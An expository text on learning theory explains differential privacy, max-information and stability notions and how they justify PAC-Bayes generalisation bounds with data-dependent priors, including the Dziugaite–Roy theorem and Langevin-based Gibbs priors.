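Suppose an algorithm must publish the average of n numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing one number moves the average by at most 1/n. The Laplace mechanism adds noise x with density proportional to exp(−nε|x|). Shifting this density by at most 1/n changes its value at any point by a factor of at most exp(nε · 1/n) = e^ε, so the noisy average is ε-differentially private.

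With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the noise is smaller than 0.003 in 95% of draws, which is small compared with the 0.014 by which the exact average can already differ from the true mean. Large outputs need much more noise. If the algorithm publishes a million averages, one example can shift all of them at once, so each needs noise with a typical size of about 1,000, although the averages lie between 0 and 1.

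Post-processing a private output, without using the sample again, gives a result that is private with the same ε. If f is the later computation, then f(A(S)) lands in a set O exactly when A(S) lands in the set of outputs that f sends to O, and the definition already covers that event. A learner can therefore compute a weight vector privately and build a Gaussian prior around it, and the prior will be private too. The guarantee must cover the centre itself, not just random draws from the prior, because the KL term depends on the centre.

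Privacy parameters add when private algorithms are combined. If a learner chooses the centre of a prior with an ε₁-private algorithm and its variance with an ε₂-private one, the two choices together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-private, even if the choice of variance depends on the chosen centre.

We can turn S into any other sample by replacing one example at a time, and each replacement changes a probability by a factor of at most e^ε. If the samples differ in k examples, the factor is therefore at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. If they differ in all n examples, the factor is at most e^(nε), and the noisy average reaches this limit. For example, a sample of 10,000 zeros and a sample of 10,000 ones have averages 1 apart, and with ε = 0.1 the densities of the two noisy averages differ by a factor of e^1000 at some points.

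### Privacy compared with uniform stability

Differential privacy implies uniform stability of the expected loss. Wang, Lei and Fienberg (2015), in *Learning with Differential Privacy*, show that for losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the expected loss on any input by at most e^ε − 1. The expected loss is the average, over thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. Privacy lets each of these probabilities grow by a factor of at most e^ε, so the expected loss grows by at most the same factor. Since the expected loss was at most 1, it rises by at most e^ε − 1. This bound is about 0.01 for ε = 0.01, but it is uninformative once ε exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because the bound is then above 1 and losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

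Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding limit for approximate privacy, e^ε − 1 + δ_priv, in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*. They expect it to be loose because it must hold for every private algorithm. They study training spread over many participants, some of whom may send corrupted updates. When privacy was weak, adding noise made training less stable because it interfered with the rule that guards against corrupted updates. More noise improved stability only when privacy was strong.

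Stability does not imply differential privacy, as Wang and colleagues note. The support vector machine of the previous section is stable but deterministic, so it is not private for any ε. With a Gaussian kernel, the trained classifier is a weighted sum of terms for some of the training points, called support vectors, so anyone who uses it needs a copy of those points.

Uniform stability is also not preserved under post-processing, as Dwork and colleagues pointed out in 2014. It ensures that the outputs from two datasets that differ in one example have nearly equal losses. The outputs themselves need not be the same, and a later computation can turn a difference in the tenth decimal place into two unrelated predictors.

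### Max-information

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, introduced max-information to measure how strongly an output depends on the sample. Let Y = A(S) be the output on a random sample S, and let S* be a fresh sample that has the same distribution as S but is independent of Y. The max-information between S and Y is the smallest k such that, for every set E of pairs,

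P((S, Y) ∈ E) ≤ e^k · P((S*, Y) ∈ E).

The approximate version allows a small additive term b on the right:

P((S, Y) ∈ E) ≤ e^k · P((S*, Y) ∈ E) + b.

Here k is a natural logarithm, as in Dziugaite and Roy's work. Dwork and colleagues measure it in bits, so their formulas contain an extra factor of log₂ e.

The definition applies to any undesirable event. Suppose that, for each fixed output y, only one sample in a million has some bad property, such as being misleading about y. If Y depends on the sample and the max-information is 5, the pair (S, Y) has the bad property with probability at most e^5 ≈ 148 in a million. If 5 is only the approximate max-information for b = 0.01, the limit is about 0.0101. In PAC-Bayes theory, the bad event is the bound with prior Y failing on S. This has probability at most δ when the prior is fixed, and max-information limits how much that probability can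 grow when the prior is learned from S.

Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, expresses these quantities through a single random variable, the log-ratio

ln( p(Y given S) / p(Y) ),

where p(Y) is the probability of the output averaged over all samples. The largest value of the log-ratio is the max-information, and its mean is the mutual information. If the log-ratio is at most k except with probability b, the approximate max-information is at most k. Suppose, as before, that 80% of samples lead to spam filter A and 20% to filter B. The log-ratio is ln(1/0.8) = 0.22 when the output is A and ln(1/0.2) = 1.61 when it is B. The max-information is therefore 1.61 and the mutual information 0.50, while the approximate max-information for b = 0.2 is at most 0.22.

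### What privacy implies for max-information

Dwork and colleagues prove two limits for an ε-differentially private algorithm. Its max-information is at most

nε,

and if the examples are independent, its approximate max-information is at most

nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/b)/2).

The bound nε follows from group privacy. For any sample S, the probability of an output y is at most e^(nε) times its probability on any other sample. Averaging over the other sample gives p(y given S) ≤ e^(nε) · p(y), so the log-ratio never exceeds nε. This argument does not require the examples to be independent.

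The smaller limit comes from treating the log-ratio, for a fixed output y, as a function g(S) of the sample. Privacy ensures that replacing one example changes g by at most ε. If S is drawn independently of y, the mean of g is at most 0 by Jensen's inequality, and McDiarmid's inequality shows that g(S) exceeds t with probability at most exp(−2t²/(nε²)). The log-ratio is therefore rarely larger than a few times ε√n for such a sample.

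The sample that actually produced y is not unrelated to it. By Bayes' rule, once we know that the output was y, each sample becomes e^(g(S)) times as likely as before. Samples with a log-ratio near t therefore gain a factor of e^t, and their probability is at most about

exp(t − 2t²/(nε²)).

The exponent is negative only when t is larger than nε²/2, which is why that term appears in the result. Increasing t from there by ε√(n ln(2/b)/2) makes the probability smaller than b/2. To cover all larger values too, Dwork and colleagues divide them into slices with probabilities of at most b/2, b/4, b/8 and so on, so the total is at most b.

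A simple example shows why the typical case gives ε² and the worst case gives ε. Suppose each of 10,000 examples is a yes or a no with equal probability, and an algorithm publishes all of them after flipping each with probability 0.475. Since 0.525/0.475 is about e^0.1, the algorithm is private with ε = 0.1. Each published answer that matches the true one adds 0.049 to the log-ratio, and each flipped answer subtracts 0.051. If no answer were flipped, the log-ratio would be 488. In practice about 52.5% match, so the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and the total is about 12.5, with a standard deviation of 5. Each contribution has a size of about ε/2, and matches outnumber flips by a fraction ε/2 of the answers, so the average contribution per example is of order ε².

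Lampert and colleagues improved the second limit in 2026 to nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/b)/2). They note that a rate of nε² was already known to be the best possible. In the example with flipped answers, the mean of the log-ratio is nε²/8, so the constant cannot be improved either. The log-ratio in this example stays below about 22 with probability 97.5%. The table gives the three limits for n = 10,000 and b = 0.025.

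| ε | Worst case, nε | Dwork and colleagues, independent examples | Lampert and colleagues, independent examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,148 | 1,386 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 64.8 | 26.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.48 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Once ε falls to about 1/√n, which is 0.01 here, the output carries only one or two units of information regardless of sample size. If ε is instead held fixed, the information grows in proportion to n.

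### Algorithms that test the definitions

Some simple algorithms satisfy some of these notions but not others. In the table, each example is a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a continuous distribution, except in the row on yes/no answers. The loss of an output on an example is the distance between them, capped at 1.

| Algorithm | Smallest ε | Uniform stability at most | Approximate max-information, b < 1 |
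|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the sample | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishes one random example | none | 1/n | infinite |
| Publishes the exact mean | none | 1/n | infinite |
| Publishes the exact mean of n yes/no answers | none | 1/n | at most ln((n + 1)/b) |
| Publishes the mean with Laplace noise | ε | 1/n | at most nε²/8 + ε√(n ln(1/b)/2) |

Privacy guarantees that the empirical risk is close to the risk, but it does not make either of them small. An algorithm that ignores the sample is perfectly private but can be useless. Wang and colleagues consider predictors that are finite sets of points, with a loss of 1 whenever a new point falls outside the set. Under a continuous distribution, every such predictor has a risk of 1. Always returning the empty set is private with ε = 0, and its empirical risk is also 1. Returning the sample gives an empirical risk of 0 but still a risk of 1, as with the lookup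 table.

Publishing one random example reveals one person's data completely. Replacing an example raises the probability that the new one is published from 0 to 1/n. Since 0 multiplied by e^ε is still 0, the algorithm is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. Its max-information is infinite because the output is certain to be in the real sample and has probability 0 of being in an independent one. However, the algorithm satisfies approximate privacy with ε = 0 and δ_priv = 1/n. Lampert and colleagues prove that approximate privacy guarantees no finite bound on the approximate max-information with parameter b when b is below n · δ_priv, which equals 1 here.

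A prior built from that one example would still do almost no harm. Memorising one training example lowers a predictor's empirical risk by at most 1/n, and the other n − 1 examples remain independent of the predictor. Small max-information is therefore sufficient but not necessary for learning a prior safely. Smith extends the argument to algorithms that select k examples by any rule and publish them. He bounds the information that the selection carries about the other examples by the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k out of n. For 10 examples out of 10,000, the bound is 77. Support vector machines in d dimensions belong to this class when d is small, because d + 1 training points determine the classifier.

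Smith notes that an analyst can choose a function whose exact sample average reveals every data point in its low-order digits. For instance, suppose nine examples each take a value from 1 to 6, and the function maps x to 10^(−x). If the nine results add up to 0.203013, the value 1 occurred twice, 3 occurred three times, 5 once and 6 three times. The analyst can then define a function that is 1 on the sampled points and 0 elsewhere, with a sample average of 1 and a true mean close to 0. Adding Laplace noise to the first average destroys these digits and barely reduces accuracy.

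The mean of n yes/no answers has only n + 1 possible values, which limits how much it can reveal about the sample. Dwork and colleagues prove that an algorithm with k possible outputs has an approximate max-information of at most ln(k/b). For the mean of 10,000 answers and b = 0.025, this bound is 12.9, although the algorithm is not differentially private for any ε. Publishing many such means can lead to overfitting. In one of Smith's examples, the label is a coin flip unrelated to the features. An analyst asks how often each of n yes/no features agrees with the label, then takes a majority vote of the features that agree more than half the time. The resulting classifier is right on about 67% of the sample and 50% of new data.

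### Mutual information and KL-type stability

Mutual information, the average of the log-ratio, is too weak to control rare events. Consider an algorithm that receives 10,000 fair coin flips, publishes all of them with probability 0.001 and otherwise publishes nothing. Its max-information is 10,000 · ln 2, or 6,931, and its mutual information is a thousandth of that, 6.9. The total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability with the real sample and with an independent one, is only 0.001. The approximate max-information with b = 0.001 is 0, because its definition allows an additive error of b in each event's probability, which covers the rare case where the flips are published.

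Dwork and colleagues show more generally that if the mutual information is k bits, an event with probability p for an independent sample can have probability as high as k/(2 log₂(1/p)) for the sample actually used. With one bit and p equal to one in a million, this is 2.5%. One bit of max-information limits the probability to two in a million. The difference matters for PAC-Bayes bounds with a small δ, which concern such rare events.

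Several other definitions also compare an algorithm's output distributions on neighbouring samples, but they bound the average log-ratio rather than the maximum. *Calibrating Noise to Variance in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Feldman and Steinke, 2017) uses KL stability, which limits the KL divergence between the output distributions for two samples that differ in one example. Post-processing preserves KL stability, and the KL bounds add up when one algorithm follows another. Feldman and Steinke also use a weaker version that averages over which example changes.

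Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee (2026), in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_{\alpha}$*, compare a family of dependence measures indexed by α. At α = 1 the measure is twice the total variation distance, and at α = 2 it depends on how much the output density varies between samples. Larger α puts more weight on extreme density ratios. At α = 1 the bound contains the worst possible gap between empirical risk and risk, which need not shrink as n grows. For larger α this factor falls as 1/√n, but the dependence measure is larger, so the best α varies by problem. Their results bound the average gap between risk and empirical risk, whereas PAC-Bayes bounds hold with high probability for the sample at hand.

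Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, instead study which classes of predictors have a learning algorithm that is stable in a given sense. They call a definition "Bayesian" if it requires the algorithm's output distribution to stay close to some prior. Their KL-stability requires the KL term to grow more slowly than n for nearly all samples. The prior may be fixed across all data distributions D or depend on D.

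Moran and colleagues prove that a class has a purely private learner if and only if it has a KL-stable learner whose prior is the same for every D. One direction of the proof uses an earlier result that if a private learner exists, there is a fixed prior and a polynomial q such that a predictor drawn from the prior has probability at least 1/q(n) of perfectly fitting any given sample that some predictor in the class can fit. The new learner draws predictors from this prior until one fits the sample perfectly. Its output distribution is the prior restricted to perfectly fitting predictors, so its KL term is at most ln q(n). In principle, then, whenever a class can be learned in this setting with pure privacy, a prior fixed in advance gives a KL term that grows only like ln n. They do not consider the time needed to find a fitting predictor, which could be prohibitive for a neural network.

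If the prior may depend on D, KL-stability corresponds to approximate privacy and to mutual information that grows more slowly than n. It also corresponds to bounded max-information, but only when the set of possible examples is finite. Threshold classifiers on the real line, which output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it, are easy to learn from data. But no private algorithm can learn them, so by these equivalences no learner for them keeps the KL term small compared with n under every D, even when the prior may be tailored to D.

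Moran and colleagues call such an equivalence weak because it concerns the class and not the algorithm, so a KL-stable learner need not itself be private. Converting one kind of learner into another can also require far more data. *Stability is Stable* (Bun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of estimating the biases of d independent coins. Without any stability requirement, a number of samples proportional to ln d is enough. Approximate privacy raises this to about √d, and perfect generalisation, which requires the output distribution to be nearly the same for almost all samples from D, raises it to about d. For a million coins, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, these sample sizes are 14, 1,000 and 1,000,000.

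## The Dziugaite–Roy bound for privately chosen priors

For any fixed prior, the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound fails on a small set of samples. A learner who picks the prior after seeing the data can choose one whose bound fails on that sample, as the lookup table always does. A valid bound for a learned prior must therefore restrict either which priors the learner can choose or how the choice depends on the data.

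### Lists and grids of priors

The simplest restriction is to choose the prior from a list fixed in advance. A union bound then splits the failure probability δ among the priors on the list. If the j-th prior on an infinite list gets 6δ/(π²j²), the numerator of its bound grows by about 2 ln j + 0.5, which is 14.3 for the thousandth prior.

A prior with continuous parameters needs a grid over them and a proof that the bound changes little between neighbouring grid points. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) takes this approach for priors with far fewer parameters than the model. The failure probability grows in proportion to the number of grid points, and the final bound includes a small term for the distance to the nearest grid point.

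With two parameters and 1,000 values for each, the grid adds 13.8 to the numerator. This term grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a grid is impractical for choosing the centre of a prior over a large network. Allowing just two values for each of a million weights adds 693,000, more than eleven times the n = 60,000 of MNIST.

The union bound becomes looser with every prior on the list, including those that hardly any sample would lead to. The alternative is to fix one learning algorithm in advance and allow only the priors that it outputs. Fixing the algorithm is not enough by itself, because a fixed algorithm can still build a lookup table from the sample. The approach works if the algorithm is stable enough, and Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2018 that differential privacy is sufficient.

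### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that the examples are independent, that losses lie between 0 and 1, and that an ε-differentially private algorithm computes a prior P_S from the sample S. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, over both the sample and the algorithm's own randomness, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q, P_S) + ln(4√n/δ)) / n + ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)).

The ordinary bound has ln(2√n/δ) in place of ln(4√n/δ) and lacks the two terms with ε. Otherwise the two bounds are the same.

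To prove the theorem, take any distribution P and let Fail(P) be the set of samples on which the ordinary bound, with prior P and confidence parameter δ′, is wrong for at least one posterior. For each fixed P, a random sample falls in Fail(P) with probability at most δ′.

Now draw S and compute P_S from it, and let S* be a fresh sample that is independent of P_S. Whatever the algorithm returned, S* falls in Fail(P_S) with probability at most δ′. The learner needs the same kind of guarantee for S itself. Max-information provides it, because it limits how much likelier an event can be for the real pair (S, P_S) than for the independent pair (S*, P_S). If k is the approximate max-information for a slack b, then

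P(S ∈ Fail(P_S)) ≤ e^k · P(S* ∈ Fail(P_S)) + b ≤ e^k · δ′ + b.

The right-hand side equals δ when δ′ = e^(−k) · (δ − b). The ordinary bound contains δ′ only in the term ln(2√n/δ′), which becomes

ln(2√n/(δ − b)) + k.

The max-information is therefore added to the KL term in the numerator. Setting b = δ/2, substituting the bound k ≤ nε²/2 + ε√(n ln(2/b)/2) from Dwork and colleagues, and dividing by n gives the theorem.

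To use a data-dependent prior, the learner in effect requires the ordinary bound to hold with much higher confidence. For n = 60,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, k is 6.6 and δ′ is 0.000033. For ε = 0.1, k is 336 and δ′ is about 2 × 10^(−148). Such a small failure probability is tolerable because the bound depends on δ′ only through its logarithm.

The slack b can be any number between 0 and δ, but Dziugaite and Roy found that the best choice hardly improves on δ/2. With ε = 0.1, for instance, the best b is about 0.041, which makes a numerator of at least 346 smaller by about 1 than it is with δ/2. They call the theorem a straightforward application of the results on privacy and max-information, and see their contribution as the use of private algorithms to choose priors.

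### What each assumption does

The proof uses the independence of the examples twice, once in the ordinary bound and once in the limit on max-information that is quadratic in ε. If the examples depend on each other, privacy still limits the max-information to nε, and a single ε replaces the two privacy terms. For ε = 0.1 and n = 60,000, this raises their total from 0.0056 to 0.1. The proof must also start from a bound that allows dependent examples. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) surveys such bounds for problems in which a learner chooses actions and observes their rewards. Earlier rewards can influence later actions, so the proofs rely on martingales, sequences whose expected next value, given the past, is the current one.

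The loss needs a known maximum, which the learner can rescale to 1. Without one, the risk can come entirely from rare, large losses that the sample misses. Suppose a predictor has a loss of 1,000,000 on one input in a million and no loss on the others. Its risk is 1, but a sample of 60,000 contains no such input 94% of the time, so the empirical risk is usually 0. This requirement comes from the ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, since the privacy step does not involve the loss. Dziugaite and Roy note that their approach extends to existing PAC-Bayes bounds for heavy-tailed losses.

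The theorem also requires pure privacy, but the usual private training methods for neural networks satisfy only approximate privacy. Lampert and colleagues showed that approximate privacy limits the max-information only if b is at least n · δ_priv. With n = 60,000 and b = 0.025, δ_priv can therefore be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁷.

The posterior does not need to be private. Outside Fail(P_S), the bound holds for all posteriors at once, so the learner can start from the private prior, train on the same sample without adding noise, and minimise the bound directly. A bound that held only for a posterior fixed before the sample was drawn would be of little use, because ordinary concentration inequalities already give tighter results for that case.

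Finally, the algorithm and its ε must be fixed before the learner sees the sample. Suppose a learner wants to compare five private priors, each with ε = 0.01. Treating the five runs as one algorithm raises the total privacy parameter to 0.05 and k from 6.6 to 93. Applying the theorem to each run separately with δ = 0.01 instead adds only 2.2 to each numerator. All five bounds then hold together with probability at least 95%, so the learner can keep the smallest. A learner can try several values of ε in the same way.

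### The cost of privacy

The table gives the cost ε²/2 + ε√(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) for n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05. The third column multiplies this cost by n to give the equivalent increase in the KL term. The next two columns give the risk bound for a posterior that equals the prior and makes no training errors, and for one with a training error of 0.02 and a KL term of 3,000. The last column gives the cost under the tighter limit on max-information that Lampert and colleagues proved in 2026.

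| ε | Added cost | Equivalent KL term | Risk at most (error 0, KL 0) | Risk at most (error 0.02, KL 3,000) | Added cost, 2026 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000007 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.099 | 0.000006 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6.6 | 0.0003 | 0.099 | 0.00007 |
| 0.1 | 0.0056 | 336 | 0.006 | 0.105 | 0.0018 |
| 0.5 | 0.128 | 7,681 | 0.120 | 0.222 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.506 | 30,363 | 0.397 | 0.479 | 0.131 |

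Privacy at ε = 0.01 adds almost nothing to the risk bound. At ε = 1, the bound is about 0.40 even for a predictor with no training errors, which is close to the 0.5 risk of random guessing between two classes. The 2026 limit reduces this bound to 0.12.

Above ε = 0.012, most of the privacy penalty is the ε²/2 term, which does not depend on n. Collecting more data at a fixed ε therefore can't make the bound tight. With ε = 0.1, the right-hand side stays above 0.005 even with a billion examples, whereas the ordinary bound shrinks as 1/n for a given KL term.

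### Choosing ε

A smaller ε reduces the penalty that privacy adds to the bound, but it also limits how much the prior can depend on the data, so the prior may be far from any posterior with low empirical risk. A private prior with ε = 0.1 improves on a fixed prior only if it lowers the KL term by more than about 337. If it lowers the term from 3,000 to 1,000, the bound for a training error of 0.02 falls from 0.099 to 0.065.

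A simplified case makes the trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose that training returns the average of n vectors with d coordinates, each vector of length at most 1, and that the posterior is a Gaussian around this average with spread σ = 0.01. Replacing one vector moves the average by at most 2/n. As in the Laplace mechanism, adding a random vector x with density proportional to exp(−nε‖x‖/2) makes the average ε-private. The prior is a Gaussian of the same spread around the noisy average. The noise has a typical length of 2d/(nε), so the KL term is about

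(2d/(nε))² / (2σ²).

The table gives the results for n = 60,000, d = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

| ε | Privacy cost, as a KL term | KL term due to the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 55,556 | 55,562 |
| 0.03 | 38 | 6,173 | 6,211 |
| 0.1 | 336 | 556 | 892 |
| 0.3 | 2,809 | 62 | 2,871 |
| 1 | 30,363 | 6 | 30,368 |

The lowest total is about 860, at ε = 0.12, where nε²/2 equals the KL term. Dziugaite and Roy likewise recommend balancing the direct penalty from ε against its effect on the KL term. A fixed prior centred at zero would have a KL term of at most 1/(2σ²) = 5,000, so the private prior can improve on it substantially. With the 2026 limit on max-information, the lowest total falls to about 460.

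However, the best total is roughly 2d/(√n · σ), which grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. With the 2018 theorem, it reaches 5,000 at about 6,000 coordinates, and beyond that the fixed prior at zero gives the better guarantee. For a million coordinates, it is over 800,000. Dziugaite and Roy observe that the best ε is often much less than one, and that this much privacy can be hard to achieve.

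### Converting other bounds

Rivasplata and colleagues turned the argument into a general recipe in 2020. Let f(S, h) be any function of the sample and a predictor, and let E_Q[f] be its average over predictors drawn from Q. Suppose that for every fixed prior P, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q, P) + ln(ζ/δ),

where ζ may depend on n. Then for a prior P_S computed from the sample, with probability at least 1 − δ,

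E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q, P_S) + ln(2ζ/δ) + I,

where I is the approximate max-information between S and P_S for b = δ/2. The proof is the one above with f in place of n · kl. Setting f = n · kl and ζ = 2√n gives the Dziugaite–Roy theorem.

The recipe also covers a bound due to Catoni, which uses

f = −n ln(1 − (1 − e^(−λ)) · L(h)) − λn · L̂(h)

for a constant λ > 0 fixed in advance. For independent losses between 0 and 1, the average of e^(−λ · loss) is at most 1 − (1 − e^(−λ)) · L(h). The average of e^f over samples is therefore at most 1, so ζ = 1. With a private prior and δ = 0.05, the logarithm in the numerator is then ln(2/δ) = 3.7 instead of 9.9. The saving of 6.2 nearly pays for privacy at ε = 0.01 with n = 60,000. In exchange, the learner must fix λ beforehand or pay for a list of values.

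The recipe works without independent data or bounded losses if the original bound does. It requires small max-information, but not privacy. Lampert and colleagues point out that the 2020 paper's only examples are private algorithms, but choosing the prior from a finite list also works. The max-information is then at most ln(K/b) for K priors, so for K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05 the recipe adds 11.3 to the numerator. The union bound adds only 6.9, so it is still better for finite lists.

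Lampert and colleagues also consider the case in which the posterior equals the learned prior. The KL term is then zero, so the theorem bounds the risk of the private predictor, with only the max-information and a logarithm in the numerator.

### What must be private

In the Dziugaite–Roy theorem, the private algorithm outputs the prior itself, so for a Gaussian prior of fixed spread, the centre must be private. Appendix C of the 2020 paper instead defines P_S as private if replacing one example changes the probability that P_S gives to any set of predictors by a factor of at most e^ε. This condition applies to a single predictor drawn from P_S, and it can hold even if the distribution as a whole reveals a great deal about the data.

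Suppose the sample S consists of n numbers between 0 and 1 from a continuous distribution, and P_S is a Laplace distribution centred on their mean, with density proportional to exp(−nε|h − mean|). A draw from P_S is the mean plus Laplace noise, so it is ε-private. But P_S itself determines the exact mean, so the max-information between S and P_S is infinite, as it is for an algorithm that publishes the exact mean.

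The recipe adds a penalty for the max-information between S and the whole distribution P_S. Under the definition in Appendix C, however, the limit that Dwork and colleagues proved for private algorithms applies only to a draw from P_S. Rivasplata and colleagues say that the max-information of P_S needs special care, but they then apply that limit to it. Their version of the Dziugaite–Roy theorem therefore assumes only that draws are private, and it is false under that assumption.

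A variant of the lookup table shows why. The labels are fair coin flips, and there are so many possible inputs that a sample almost never contains the same one twice. The predictors are all the functions from inputs to labels. The prior P_S weights each function by e^(−0.05m), where m is the number of sample labels that the function gets wrong. Replacing one example changes each weight, and therefore their sum, by a factor of at most e^0.05, so a draw from P_S is differentially private with ε = 0.1.

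Under this prior, a function matches any given sample label with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.05)) = 0.5125, independently of the others. Let the posterior be the prior restricted to functions that match all n labels. Then

KL(Q, P_S) = −n ln 0.5125 = 0.6685n.

The posterior has an empirical risk of 0 and a risk of 0.5, so the left-hand side of the bound is ln 2 = 0.6931. With n = 60,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.6685 + 0.0056 + 0.0002, or about 0.674, so the bound fails on practically every sample.

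Dziugaite and Roy's theorem does not apply to this prior, because the weights as a whole reveal every label in the sample. A remark at the end of Appendix C gives a weaker but correct result for priors with private draws. Replacing P_S by the prior for some fixed sample changes the average of e^f by a factor of at most e^(nε), which adds ε to the right-hand side of the bound. In the example ε is 0.1, which raises the right-hand side to about 0.77, above ln 2.

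To get the smaller quadratic penalty, the learner must draw first and then build the prior around the draw. In the Laplace example, the learner would publish one noisy mean and centre the prior there. With n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and Gaussians of spread 0.01 for both prior and posterior, the noise adds about 0.01 to the KL term on average. Lampert and colleagues state their theorem for this setup, in which the algorithm outputs, for example, a weight vector and the learner constructs the prior from that output alone. A prior centred on the exact output of a stable algorithm requires a different proof, which Maurer gave in 2024 for Gaussian priors by bounding the average of e^f directly, without using privacy.

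## Gibbs priors, Langevin sampling and the 2018 experiments

To use the 2018 theorem, a learner needs a private algorithm that outputs a good centre for the prior. Adding noise to trained weights works for a few thousand weights, but the noise grows with the number of weights, and the learner must first know how far one example can move them. The exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar proposed in 2007, avoids both problems because it needs only a limit on how much one example can change the training loss. Dziugaite and Roy chose the centres of their priors with a noisy form of gradient descent that approximates this mechanism.

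### The exponential mechanism

Start from a base distribution over weight vectors, such as a wide Gaussian. The mechanism draws one weight vector w with a probability proportional to

base(w) · exp(−τ · L̃(w)),

where L̃(w) is the average training loss on the sample and τ is the inverse temperature. This is a Gibbs distribution. At τ = 0 it equals the base distribution, and as τ grows it concentrates on weights with a low training loss.

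Suppose the loss on a single example lies in an interval of length Δ. Replacing one of the n examples then changes L̃(w) by at most Δ/n for every w, so exp(−τL̃(w)) changes by a factor of at most e^(τΔ/n). The normalising constant is the average of exp(−τL̃(w)) under the base distribution, so it changes by at most the same factor. The density is the ratio of the two, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(2τΔ/n), and one draw is differentially private with ε = 2τΔ/n.

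Neural networks usually train on the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit. Dziugaite and Roy replaced p with e^(−4) + (1 − 2e^(−4))p, which lies between 0.018 and 0.982, so the loss never exceeds 4. With Δ = 4, τ = 1,000 and n = 50,000, ε is 0.16 and privacy adds about 0.014 to the right-hand side of the bound at δ = 0.05. The tighter 2026 limit on max-information would reduce this to 0.004. At τ = 10,000, ε is 1.6 and the 2018 privacy term is 1.29, which makes the bound useless.

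The number of weights does not appear in ε, but it affects the expected training loss of the sampled weights. Near a minimum where the loss is quadratic, each curved direction adds 1/(2τ) to that expected loss, so a thousand such directions at τ = 1,000 add 0.5. Flat directions add nothing, and large networks have many of them.

The privacy guarantee covers a single draw, and a second draw would double ε. Dziugaite and Roy therefore used the whole privacy budget to choose the prior's centre and fixed its covariance in advance.

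### A centre that is only close to a private one

No known method draws exact samples from a Gibbs distribution over the weights of a network. The output of an approximate sampler need not satisfy pure differential privacy, which limits the probability ratio for every event, however unlikely. The output would satisfy approximate differential privacy if its distribution were close to the Gibbs distribution in total variation, but many samplers have no useful bound on that distance.

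Dziugaite and Roy's way round this starts from the observation that a randomised classifier hardly changes when its weights move slightly. Let w\* be an exact draw from the Gibbs distribution, which the learner cannot produce, and let w be the centre that the learner has. P\* and P are Gaussian priors around w\* and w with the same variance σ². For any posterior Q,

KL(Q, P\*) = KL(Q, P) + Q[ln(P/P\*)],

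where Q[·] is the average over weights drawn from Q. The identity follows from the same split of the logarithm as for the oracle prior. Since P\* is private, the 2018 theorem holds for it, and the learner may put the right-hand side of the identity in place of the KL term. KL(Q, P) involves only distributions that the learner has, so the remaining task is to limit the correction Q[ln(P/P\*)].

For two Gaussians of equal spread, ln(P/P\*) at a weight vector v is

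‖w − w\*‖²/(2σ²) + ⟨w − w\*, v − w⟩/σ².

If D is the distance between w and w\* in units of σ, the correction is at most D²/2 plus D times the average distance between v and w in the same units. For a Gibbs posterior built on P with inverse temperature τ, Dziugaite and Roy state that this average distance is at most √(2τΔ) + √(2/π).

That last step is correct only for a network with a single weight. A Gaussian vector with 800,000 coordinates lies about 900σ from its centre on average, so at τ = 0, where Q equals P, the distance is about 900 and the stated limit is 0.8. The conclusion survives because the correction depends only on the component of v − w along the line through w and w\*. Under P this component is a standard normal variable, however many weights there are. The change-of-measure inequality then limits its average under Q to √(2KL(Q, P)), which is at most √(2τΔ) for a Gibbs posterior.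 The correction is therefore at most

D²/2 + D√(2τΔ).

For Δ = 4, n = 50,000 and a posterior at τ = 30,000, a distance of D = 1 adds 0.01 to the right-hand side of the bound, and D = 10 adds 0.10. D is measured over the whole weight vector, so in a network of 800,000 weights, D = 1 allows an average shift of only about 0.001σ per weight.

The learner's centre w for the Gaussian prior need not be private. Dziugaite and Roy point out that it could even reveal the entire sample, for instance in its last digits. Those digits barely affect the KL term between the posterior and the prior, because they are small compared with the prior's spread σ.

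### Langevin dynamics and the assumption behind it

To get near a Gibbs draw, Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), an algorithm by Welling and Teh from 2011. Each step estimates the gradient of the training loss from a small batch of examples, moves the weights downhill and adds Gaussian noise:

w ← w − η · gradient + √(2η/τ) · noise.

Here η is the step size. Without the noise, the update is ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Under regularity conditions, the distribution of w approaches the Gibbs distribution with inverse temperature τ as the number of steps grows and the step size shrinks.

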